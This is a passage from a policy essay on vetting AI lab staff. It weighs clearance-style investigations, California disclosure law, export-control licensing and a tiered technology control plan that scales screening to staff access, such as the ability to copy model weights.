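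US law generally prohibits employers from discriminating by national origin and limits discrimination by citizenship, with exceptions where a law or government contract requires it. A contractor can usually rely on such an exception to reserve a classified job for US citizens, but a lab that did the same on its own initiative probably could not. Thiergart and colleagues leave open how to screen non-US citizens and staff at foreign offices, although this may be the hardest part of the system for an AI lab.

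Clearance questionnaires also raise privacy and security concerns. A completed one describes a person's relatives, foreign contacts, finances and past troubles. A lab that collected one from every employee would hold information that could be used to pressure any of them. Hackers stole such a collection from the Office of Personnel Management in what RAND calls the largest breach of US federal data in history. A lab would have to protect these files about as well as its research, and it would be safer to collect them only from people whose jobs justify it.

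California's employment law also complicates background checks. If an employer hires an outside firm to investigate someone's character or contacts, the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act requires it to disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry and get written permission. The person can ask for a copy of the report. These protections are reasonable for an ordinary job applicant, but Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, an organization that works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that companies cannot sensibly hand a counterintelligence assessment to the candidate it concerns. The law does not stop a lab from requiring loaner devices or asking employees about their trips.

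### Vetting by access

Khawam and Schnabel propose a middle course between requiring clearances for everyone and doing no vetting. They want each lab with foreign staff who might access controlled information to adopt a technology control plan, a written document that sets out who may use controlled technology and under what conditions. Companies in other industries already use such plans to comply with export law. The plan covers physical and computer security, training, staff screening and regular self-checks.

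The depth of screening would depend on what a person could do with their access. For most employees, the lab would only check their immigration status and government lists of restricted people. Those who query unreleased models or test models' biological, chemical or hacking abilities would face a closer look at their ties to certain countries. The few who could copy raw model weights or switch off a model's safeguards would go through something like a clearance investigation, with a detailed questionnaire and continuing checks. Labs would also record staff prompts to internal models and the models' outputs, because a model can produce controlled information that no stored file contains.

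The closer review follows an existing arms-export rule, under which nationality alone does not bar a person from access to defense technology. The employer instead looks for "substantive contacts", such as regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with their agents or citizens, and business ties there. The researcher on the Shanghai trip would get this review because they work with unreleased models. One visit to family should not decide the outcome, but annual visits combined with a Chinese business partner and an unexplained payment might.

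This approach is fairer than the June order because it considers conduct as well as citizenship. It still weighs more heavily on people with relatives in China, since the review has to consider their family visits and contacts. The proposal also needs a rule that employees report private trips, because an employer cannot otherwise judge whether someone travels regularly to a country. No lab is publicly known to have such a rule.

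Export law sets another limit. Some license exceptions let companies share certain technology with citizens of partner countries, but no comparable exception covers Chinese citizens. If a job involves controlled technology, the lab must apply for a license for each Chinese employee and keep them off the work while it waits. For weapons-related technical data, the government's policy is to deny these licenses. Khawam and Schnabel would therefore keep some employees out of tests designed to draw weapons information from a model, but let them use models for other work. This would still exclude people by nationality, but from much less of the work.

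The plan would work better with the government's help. In June 2026, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 directed the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies, which could include help with vetting staff. The agencies could withhold sensitive findings and give the lab only a recommendation. That would ease the conflict with California's disclosure rules but make it harder for a rejected employee to learn the reason or correct a mistake. The arrangement should therefore include a way to appeal.

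Labs can adopt the more useful parts of the contractor rules without waiting for that help. A lab could require everyone who works with unreleased models to report private trips to a short list of countries, lend them a clean laptop and phone for those trips, and ask afterward whether anyone had shown unusual interest in their work. It could also ask staff to leave phones outside a few meeting rooms. These measures require no clearances or citizenship test, and an outside assessor could check whether the lab follows them. Clearance-style investigations are much more expensive and do much more harm to privacy and goodwill, so it makes sense to reserve them for the few people who could copy the weights themselves.
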